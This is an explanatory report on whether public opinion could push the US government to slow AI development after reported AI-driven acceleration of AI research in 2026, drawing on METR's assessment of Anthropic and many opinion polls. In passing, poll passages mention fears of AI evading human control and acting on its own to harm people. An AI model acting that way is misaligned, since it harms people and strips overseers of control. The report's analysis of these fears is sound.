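# Public opinion as pressure to slow AI after visible acceleration

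## What would it take for public opinion to make a government slow AI?

In many countries, majorities tell pollsters that companies are developing artificial intelligence (AI) too fast, or that governments should regulate it more strictly. Companies have meanwhile kept making their systems more capable, and these now write software, carry out research tasks and work for hours with little supervision. By December 2026 the US Congress had passed no law limiting the pace of development. Such gaps between public opinion and policy are common in democracies. Several other things have to happen before an opinion becomes policy, and most opinions, even popular ones, never do. News that AI has begun to speed up its own development might close the gap in this case.

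Some people who want AI development restrained want a slowdown, while others want a pause or a ban. A slowdown lowers the pace of development, a pause stops it for a time or until developers meet some condition, and a ban forbids a kind of system altogether. Reporters do not always distinguish these terms. On 5 June 2026 Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wanted laboratories to prepare for a "coordinated slowdown". On the same day Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, presented the same Anthropic paper as a call for a global pause mechanism, which would make a pause possible but would not itself be one. Anyone drafting a law has to choose, because a slowdown requires a way to measure speed, while a ban requires a definition of the system it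 forbids.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The paper behind both stories, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. To improve an AI system, researchers think of a change, write the code for it, test it on a large number of computer chips, study the result and try again. If an AI system can do part of that work, the next system arrives sooner. If the next system is also better at research, it can do more of the work, and its successor arrives sooner still. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end of this process, when a system can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and wrote of that stage, "We are not there yet."

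In 1966, I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines designs a better one. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet expect diminishing returns, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, faster research may produce only steady progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found them still divided, with academics more doubtful of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample doesn't represent the whole field, because 182 people were invited and the interviewers looked for candidates partly among those who had already published on self-improvement.

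By December 2026 people outside the laboratories had evidence that AI was speeding up AI research at one company, and contrary evidence from another. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), but its estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR also counted other laboratories' models. Five days later Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated research. According to Zinner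 (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold is a doubling of the pace to two years' worth of progress in one, with automation plausibly behind a substantial part of the increase; Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current ones. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had reached a different result about itself in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, and found that people remained involved even where AI had taken over some components. Then on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, in an interview summarised in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits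 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two Google statements are less contradictory than they look. The News International describes Kavukcuoglu's approach as AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next generation, which is a much lower standard than Anthropic's. A laboratory can have plenty of that help without its overall progress speeding up much, since faster coding does little good if researchers wait just as long for computing time. The difference matters for public opinion because a voter who reads that AI is "improving itself" may picture machines working alone, which nobody had reported. Bot Mutiny's unsigned summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

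Visible acceleration is faster AI progress that people outside the laboratories can see, whether through published measurements, official statements or everyday effects. By that standard, the acceleration of late 2026 was only partly visible. METR's finding reached ordinary news readers on the day of publication, through an Associated Press story that Scripps News published as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Anthropic made the announcement about its threshold in the second amendment to a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents were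 speeding up the company's own research, but it is a technical publication that few voters will open.

AI acceleration may become harder for the public to see. Seventeen of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems most useful for research to themselves. A company would have reason to do so, because selling such a system helps competitors and serving customers uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. Others in the same interviews thought that the need for revenue would force companies to sell these systems. If the first group is right, the public would learn of the fastest progress from evaluators and company filings, some time after it happened.

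### From an opinion to a law

Even if the news gets out and most people conclude that AI should be slowed down, several more things must happen before their opinion leads to policy. People must give the issue weight against their other concerns, candidates for office must differ on it, officials must expect to gain or lose votes by it, and the government must have a measure it can enact and enforce.

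Political scientists call the weight a person gives an issue, compared with other issues, its salience. Someone can favour strict rules for AI and still choose a candidate on the cost of living, immigration or party habit. Concern is diffuse when many people report a worry if asked but do not let it guide their votes, donations or protests. Concern about AI is an extreme example. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the whole sample thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as an important issue. They may not quite mean what they tell pollsters about extinction. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives.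 This fits another of the survey's results, that respondents opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where exposure to AI was already greatest.

High salience still achieves little if the candidates don't differ on AI. When both hold the same position, or neither has one, even people who vote only on AI cannot use their vote to choose between AI policies. If both parties have promised a slowdown and intend to deliver it, public pressure has already worked. But on a new subject, the lack of difference far more often means that neither party has seen a reason to take a position.

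Officials are under electoral pressure when they expect their position on an issue to win or lose them votes. A large majority can fail to create this pressure, as an invented example shows. In a district of 100,000 voters, 65,000 want AI slowed and 35,000 do not. Two candidates, A and B, would tie at 50,000 votes each if AI never came up. Some voters on each side of the question decide their vote on AI alone, and half of those on each side would otherwise have voted for A and half for B. Where the candidates differ on AI, A is the one who supports a slowdown.

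| Voters who decide on AI | For and against a slowdown | Candidates' positions | Result, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,300 to 700 | the same | 50,000 to 50,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,300 to 700 | different | 50,300 to 49,700 |
| 20,000 | 13,000 to 7,000 | different | 53,000 to 47,000 |
| 2,000 | 800 to 1,200 | different | 49,800 to 50,200 |

If 2% of the district votes on AI but the candidates don't differ on it, 65% support for a slowdown changes no votes. If they do differ, 650 people switch from B to A and 350 switch the other way, so A gains 300 votes and wins by 0.6 of a percentage point. That would decide a tied race, but A could hardly know of it beforehand, because a survey of 3,000 people has a sampling error of nearly two points either way. If 20% vote on AI, the lead grows to six points, which any campaign manager would notice. In the bottom row, the minority against a slowdown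 cares more than the majority in favour (because their jobs depend on data centers, say), and A loses by taking the popular side.

Officials respond to the electoral harm they expect, and they can misjudge it. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected a right to abortion, was unpopular in advance, but by his account the polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the court had done it. A politician who looked at how much abortion mattered to voters in 2021 would have underestimated the danger. The same could hold for AI, though the comparison is weakened by the fact that the end of *Roe* took away something people already had, on a known date and with a known party to blame, while faster AI research has no such date or party.

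A focusing event is a sudden, widely seen event that moves an issue up the public and political agenda. It can raise the issue's salience, push candidates to take sides and alarm officials within the same few weeks, so people who hope for a change in AI policy often hope for such an event, or dread it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the survey with Jain, worried that what would change the salience of AI is "a crisis". METR's assessment does not look much like one. It gave the public a ratio, with wide error bounds, for a company's scores on well-defined tasks, and did not identify anyone who had been harmed.

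Even if public fear persuaded a legislature to slow AI, a workable law would be hard to write. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement and what a meaningful independent evaluation would require, and Anthropic's experience suggests that both questions are hard to answer. In August 2026 the company reported that leading indicators showed its progress accelerating by less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report, and in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) its staff judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although they agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. If people with that much access cannot settle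 whether a threshold has been crossed, a regulator with less access would struggle to enforce it. Benchmark results also arrive after the research that produced them, so a law that waited for a measured doubling would take effect late. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed split over whether governments should set "red lines" of this sort. Almost all of them favoured requiring more transparency, which is easier to enforce but does not in itself slow AI development.

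### Pressure outside elections

Local residents can also hold up AI by opposing data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run it. A data center usually needs local permits, and a few hundred determined neighbours at a planning meeting may have more influence than millions of mildly worried people across the country. Local resistance to a nearby facility, called siting opposition, avoids the problem of low salience because noise, water and electricity bills matter a great deal to those who live next door. But it targets a particular building, so a company that loses one site can try another. The neighbours may also have no view on how fast AI should improve.

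People can also go to court, where a plaintiff needs a legal claim but not majority support. Judges can award damages or order a company to stop a practice, but they rule on particular harms under existing law and seldom on the pace of an industry. Protest mainly changes what officials expect, by showing them that some people care enough to give up a day for the cause.

Companies may also restrain themselves for fear of what customers, recruits and investors will think. AI developers are vulnerable to this pressure because they depend so heavily on outside money; a startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year. But this dependence also discourages restraint, since investors want growth, and a company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals. During 2026, employees and chief executives of AI companies called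 for a slowdown, but they addressed governments and the industry as a whole. In its safety policy, Anthropic likewise lists stricter measures that it recommends for all developers, but says, in a passage that Zinner quotes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

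## How many people want AI slowed or regulated?

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults think AI in the country is developing too quickly, and 8% think it is developing too slowly. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. Among Democrats, 76% said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The overall majority is well outside the whole sample's margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, but the Republican majority is less certain because the margin is wider for part of a sample.

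Other pollsters had found similar results earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 63% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February said AI was advancing too quickly. Fox News (2026) asked 1,005 registered voters in January about the use of AI in the country rather than its development, and six in ten said it was moving too fast. YouGov's polls for *The Economist* recorded 71% in early May and 65% three weeks later on a similar question.

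| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | US adults | 71% | – | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | US adults | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

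Pew's figure for "about right" is low partly because Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that her colleagues often offer this option because most people don't have AI at the front of their minds, and that on some questions about a fifth of respondents take it. Pew's share for "too fast" is still about as high as in other polls. This suggests that people without a firm opinion mostly choose answers other than "too fast" when they can't say "not sure", though comparing different pollsters is weak evidence.

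People who say AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want the government to slow it. None of these questions mentioned a specific measure or its trade-offs. AP-NORC also asked what the US government's priorities should be, which gives a better idea of what people have in mind. According to the Associated Press report on the poll, carried by Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his first concern was his job, and described self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He then brought up the film *Terminator* and added,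 "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

In March, 51% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected. This measures surprise, which is sometimes confused with wanting AI slowed, but people can also be pleased by progress that surprises them.

### Regulation by a government that few people trust

Support for more regulation is at least as broad as the feeling that AI is moving too fast. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of 1,397 adults, interviewed by telephone from 19 to 23 March, thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, while 13% thought it was. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed in February and March said the government had done too little,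 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Some of the difference is probably because Annenberg offered a middle answer, while Quinnipiac's respondents could only say that the government was or was not doing enough. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% said it was very urgent.

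In both of the first two surveys, Democrats were the most likely to want the government to do more and Republicans the least. Quinnipiac found that 88% of Democrats, 80% of independents and 59% of Republicans wanted this, and the Annenberg shares were 77%, 72% and 53%. Very few people in either party want rules removed. Even among Republicans in the Annenberg survey, only 7% thought the government had regulated AI too much, while 39% thought it had regulated AI about the right amount.

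Some people who want more regulation also like AI and expect good things from it. Among Annenberg's respondents who thought its effect on the country would be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, but so did 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. (The 43% is a rough figure because that group had only 84 people, according to the detailed results in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).) More than half of the whole sample expected AI to help medical research. People who hope for new medicines may want rules about fraud, privacy or children without wanting AI development to slow. Quinnipiac found that 38% of adults wanted a federal ban on AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements and 45% wanted compulsory disclosure, and neither rule would delay the next model. The 74% who want more regulation therefore include many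 people who have not asked for a slowdown.

Most Americans also have little confidence that their government can regulate AI well. In Pew's February survey, 67% had not too much or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% felt the same about companies developing and using AI responsibly. The share without confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Much of this change probably reflects views of the president, since Donald Trump, a Republican, replaced Joe Biden, a Democrat, between the two surveys. Confidence was also tied to support for Trump in a January Fox News poll, in which 63% of voters lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI, about as many as in 2023, but 57% of those who identified with his MAGA movement had confidence in it.

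Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job of handling AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On regulating AI, 24% said she would have done about the same, the largest such share among the eight areas.

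Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg survey, sees "real potential rewards to either party" that can convince voters it has the right approach. He may be right, but 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better on AI. That 65-point gap is the smallest in the survey, but it is large for an issue on which the parties had taken few opposing positions, so many people were presumably answering out of party loyalty. The 39% who trust neither party could vote for the first one to take up their concerns, or they could decide that no vote will help and vote on other issues.

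### Worry in general, and fear for human survival

Pollsters ask how people feel about AI far more often than what they want done about it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compares five US surveys of feelings about AI. Roser used only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, because panels that anyone can join can be badly wrong. In one such open panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question.

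In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the margin varied widely. Pew found in June that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Strong opinions were mostly negative. When the polling company Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

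YouGov pays people who sign up to take its surveys, and Roser left out surveys of this kind. YouGov's results on the pace of AI are close to those from random samples, so the method does not seem to have distorted them much. There is less reason to trust its results on stranger or more alarming questions.

That caution applies to a YouGov question about extinction. In its late May poll, YouGov asked people whether they agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people, everyone on Earth will die. It had adapted the statement from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky but did not name him. Among respondents, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Four months later Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", and Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

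The difference between the questions helps explain the gap between 73% and 22%. Quinnipiac's question counts anyone who is uneasy about a possibility, including people who don't expect it to happen, while agreeing with Yudkowsky's statement means accepting that death is certain to follow. The survey that Jain reported, in which 27% called extinction likely, is much closer to Yudkowsky's statement than to Quinnipiac's question. Most of the country might listen to a warning about human survival, but at most about a quarter already believe something like it.

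### How opinion has changed since 2021

These figures can't be combined into a single trend because they come from different pollsters. Gallup and Quinnipiac, for example, both ask whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup, which runs its survey with Bentley University, found 31% saying "more harm" in 2025, and its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts the figure for May 2026 at 39%, a rise of eight points. Quinnipiac's figure rose eleven points, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Comparing Gallup's 2025 figure with Quinnipiac's 2026 figure would show a rise of 24 points in about a year, but more than half of that comes from changing pollsters.

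Gallup and Quinnipiac asked different questions. Gallup asked about AI's effect on society and let respondents say it did equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did. Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on respondents' own daily lives and didn't offer that option. Quinnipiac also polls by telephone, while Gallup's survey is online. Other pollsters interview only registered voters or citizens, which leaves out some adults. So the only safe comparison is with the same pollster's earlier figure on the same question.

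Pew has the longest such series. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. The 2026 figures come from 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June.

| More concerned than excited (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
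| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the national increase came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. (Pew worded the question a little differently in 2021, as Roser points out, but the jump came later.) A product that millions of people could try for themselves seems to have shifted opinion, but the total hardly moved over the next three years, even though AI systems improved enormously. This suggests that public worry doesn't rise automatically as the technology improves.

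Pew's overall figure has stayed flat since 2023 because shifts among age groups have roughly cancelled out, with concern rising by 13 points among adults under 30 and falling by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup also found a rise among the young. The share of those aged 18 to 29 who said AI did more harm than good went from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Among all adults, that share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. From 2023 to 2025, Americans therefore seem to have been getting used to AI by Gallup's measure while their concern held steady by Pew's. The most likely reason is that the questions measure different attitudes, since people can come to see more good in AI without growing excited about it.

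Fear for jobs has risen in all three series. In Pew's polling, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup's figure for the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Quinnipiac's rose from 56% to 70% in eleven months, according to the trend tables in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Comparing each pollster only with itself gives much better evidence of a trend than combining all three into a single series.

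Demand for regulation has moved less. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who said the government was not doing enough rose from 69% to 74% between April 2025 and March 2026, which is close to what sampling error alone could produce. There was little room for a large rise because so many people already held that view. The 2026 figures on the pace of development don't form a trend, so they can't show whether more people came to think AI was moving too fast as it sped up during the year. YouGov's drop from 71% to 65% happened within three weeks and between two similar but not identical questions, and Pew's 63% in February and AP-NORC's 64% in September come from different organisations. All of these surveys predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November.

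### Who worries most

In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the two parties were about level, at 50% and 51%. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned, according to Roser. The gap between the parties has swung by about 22 points since 2023, while the share of all Americans who are more concerned has stayed the same.

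Most Democrats and Republicans now express some concern about AI, and they differ mainly in how strong that concern is. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were concerned about AI, but 49% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar division in September, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Strong concern is more likely to affect a vote, so the totals may overstate the risk a Republican candidate takes by ignoring the issue.

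The polls don't establish that Republicans moved towards Trump's position. He has opposed slowing AI down because he says China would gain an advantage. The share of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly was 66% in a YouGov poll in late May, five points behind Democrats, and 54% in an AP-NORC poll in September, 22 points behind. But the two pollsters use different panels and may classify independents who lean towards a party differently. Pew's own series shows little sign of such a shift up to June 2026, since Republican concern had barely changed from 2025 while Democratic concern had risen.

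Women worry about AI more than men do. Quinnipiac found that 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about it, and that 61% of women and 49% of men expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The gap was wider on health care, where 53% of women and 36% of men expected more harm. But nearly equal shares, 75% of women and 72% of men, thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Men who are fairly comfortable with AI evidently still want rules for it, which is another reason not to treat demand for regulation as a measure of fear.

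The results by age are mixed. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Pew found in February that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. But Fox News found that voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast, and YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think the pace was about right. In May, 69% of voters under 30 told Fox News that regulating AI was urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over.

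These results are partly consistent. Young adults use AI more and expect worse from it, especially for employment; in Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z thought it would reduce the number of jobs. But in January, 45% of voters under 30 told Fox News that AI had helped them personally and 28% that it had harmed them, while most voters overall had noticed little difference. Someone who has benefited from AI may dread its future and still feel no urgency about regulating it. The results on pace contradict each other more directly. Young people may have changed their minds between January and September, as the Pew and Gallup series suggest, or the pollsters' samples may differ. Age differences matter somewhat to officials because older people vote at higher rates, especially in midterm elections.

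People who say they know a lot about AI are both more worried and more hopeful about it. In a Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also much more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in daily life, by 40% to 22%. This is probably because people who know little about AI think about it less.

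Across all of these groups, people expect more trouble for the country than for themselves. Quinnipiac found that 70% of adults expect fewer jobs, but only 30% of employed people are concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. In YouGov's poll, 37% expected AI to affect them personally in a positive way and 35% in a negative way, but far more thought it would harm the economy than help it. Concern can therefore be very common but diffuse. This may be starting to change, because the share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose to 30% from 21% in April 2025.

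### Outside the United States

People in most other countries feel more positive about AI. Gallup polled adults in 37 countries and found that more people had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Young Americans similarly use AI heavily but distrust where it is going.

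The Ipsos survey of 32 countries found a similar divide, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Across all the countries, nearly equal numbers said AI made them excited and said it made them nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) adds that many people feel both. Ipsos has run the survey every year since 2022. Attitudes changed suddenly between the first two waves, which Ipsos attributes to ChatGPT, and have shifted little since. Pew's American surveys show the same pattern, which makes it less likely to be a result of one survey's methods.

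Pew Research Center found in 2025 that the share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI went as low as 16%, in South Korea, but that no country had more than three in ten who were mainly excited. In many countries, a larger group was equally concerned and excited. People in richer countries had also heard more about AI. Around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, so lower concern in poorer countries may partly reflect unfamiliarity. A newer Pew survey, also of 37 countries but separate from Gallup's, found that more people expect AI to cause job losses than job growth, so fear for jobs extends well beyond the countries where people dislike AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) also describes pessimism about economic inequality.

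These results don't show how many people abroad want AI slowed, because most international surveys measure only feelings such as nervousness and concern. Pew's American results show that concern is a poor proxy for views on AI's pace. In 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but 63% said it was advancing too quickly. Unless opinion changed a lot between February and June, at least a tenth of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly without being more concerned than excited. South Korea's 16% could therefore coexist with a much larger share who would prefer a slower pace, or equally with a public that wants AI to advance faster. The question Pew used there can't distinguish between the two.

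Regulation is the only policy with broad international evidence. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 70% of people across the countries it surveyed believed AI regulation was required, including majorities in almost every country, and that 43% thought their own country's existing laws were enough. In the emerging economies, half of respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. Support for regulation therefore extends to places where AI is fairly popular, just as it extends to AI optimists in the United States.

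Countries differ more over whether they trust their own government to regulate AI. *Public Opinion*, from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), puts the average share who trust their government to do this responsibly at 54%. The United States had the lowest share of any country surveyed, at 31%, while Singapore and Indonesia were both above 75%. HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most trusting and the most optimistic about AI. Perhaps people worry less about AI when they expect someone competent to control it, though trust and optimism could also share a cause, such as fast economic growth. If trust does reduce worry, the countries where people worry most about AI are also those where they least expect their government to regulate it well.

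British opinion resembles American opinion, though the evidence is weaker. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* describes a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, and concludes that people in both countries tend to be more concerned than optimistic. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review by an AI governance research organisation, finds mixed evidence on whether people are more positive or negative and on how their views are changing. It also warns against applying results from these two countries elsewhere. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, the British stood out for wanting companies to be open about their use of AI. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that an average of 80% of people across the 32 countries want this, and that the share in Britain is higher. A law that met this demand would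 require companies to label what they make with AI, but would let them keep developing it as fast as before.

Opinion in China is the hardest to establish, even though American arguments about slowing AI often depend on what China would do. Foreign pollsters need official permission to survey people there, and online panels reach educated city dwellers far more easily than villagers. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. International surveys that include China have usually found its respondents among the most favourable to AI. Their answers may well be sincere, since people in several freer Asian countries give similar ones, but they are weak evidence of whether respondents want AI to develop more slowly.

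## How much do the answers depend on the question?

Few of the polls described so far made people choose between a safety test and a ban, or between caution and a lead over China. When pollsters do force such choices, the same policy can win or lose by more than 40 points depending on the alternative.

### Standards, a pause or a ban

The most detailed test is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It used forced-choice questions, which make people pick between stated alternatives. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When the only options were the ban and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%.

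"Ban" is misleading here because the survey asked about a pause. Under the full wording, published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), building more powerful systems would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved them safe. The survey did not test a permanent ban.

The standards option was also very easy to like. It promised guardrails to stop people using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control, although the institute's own report notes that researchers treat reliable shutdown as an open problem. A voter who believed the promise had little reason to want a pause. The institute says it generally paired each option with its strongest objection, but it described the "no regulation" option only as making users responsible for illegal activity and placing no new rules on producers, without mentioning faster innovation or any other benefit.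 The 78% is therefore probably somewhat high. Questions that included the critics' arguments got lower figures, with 65% to 19% for a formal review before release and 59% to 23% for government testing of national security risks.

Answers about data centers followed the same pattern. When the choice was between a local data center with no AI rules and no data center, 57% chose no data center and 21% chose the data center. When the data center came with safety rules for its AI systems and job protections such as retraining, 47% accepted it and 38% still wanted no data center.

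A lasting ban on AI research gets much less support than a pause. A poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, found that Americans preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%, according to an article reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). When the alternative was unregulated development, the ban still got only 30%, against 34% for no regulation. That is less than half the support that the AI Policy Institute's pause got against a similar alternative. The samples differed, but the most likely reason for the gap is that the Searchlight question proposed ending research, while the AI Policy Institute's proposed delaying stronger systems until someone had shown they were safe. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on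 their own to harm people.

More people support never building a system when the system is superhuman. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. 30% said nobody should ever develop AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. About another third would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, and 16% wanted companies to go ahead as normal or as fast as possible. When respondents were asked about several approaches to advanced AI one at a time, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven, so many people must have supported both.

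### The Sanders/Casar bill and its 68%

On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause the most advanced systems below that level until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems.

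People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

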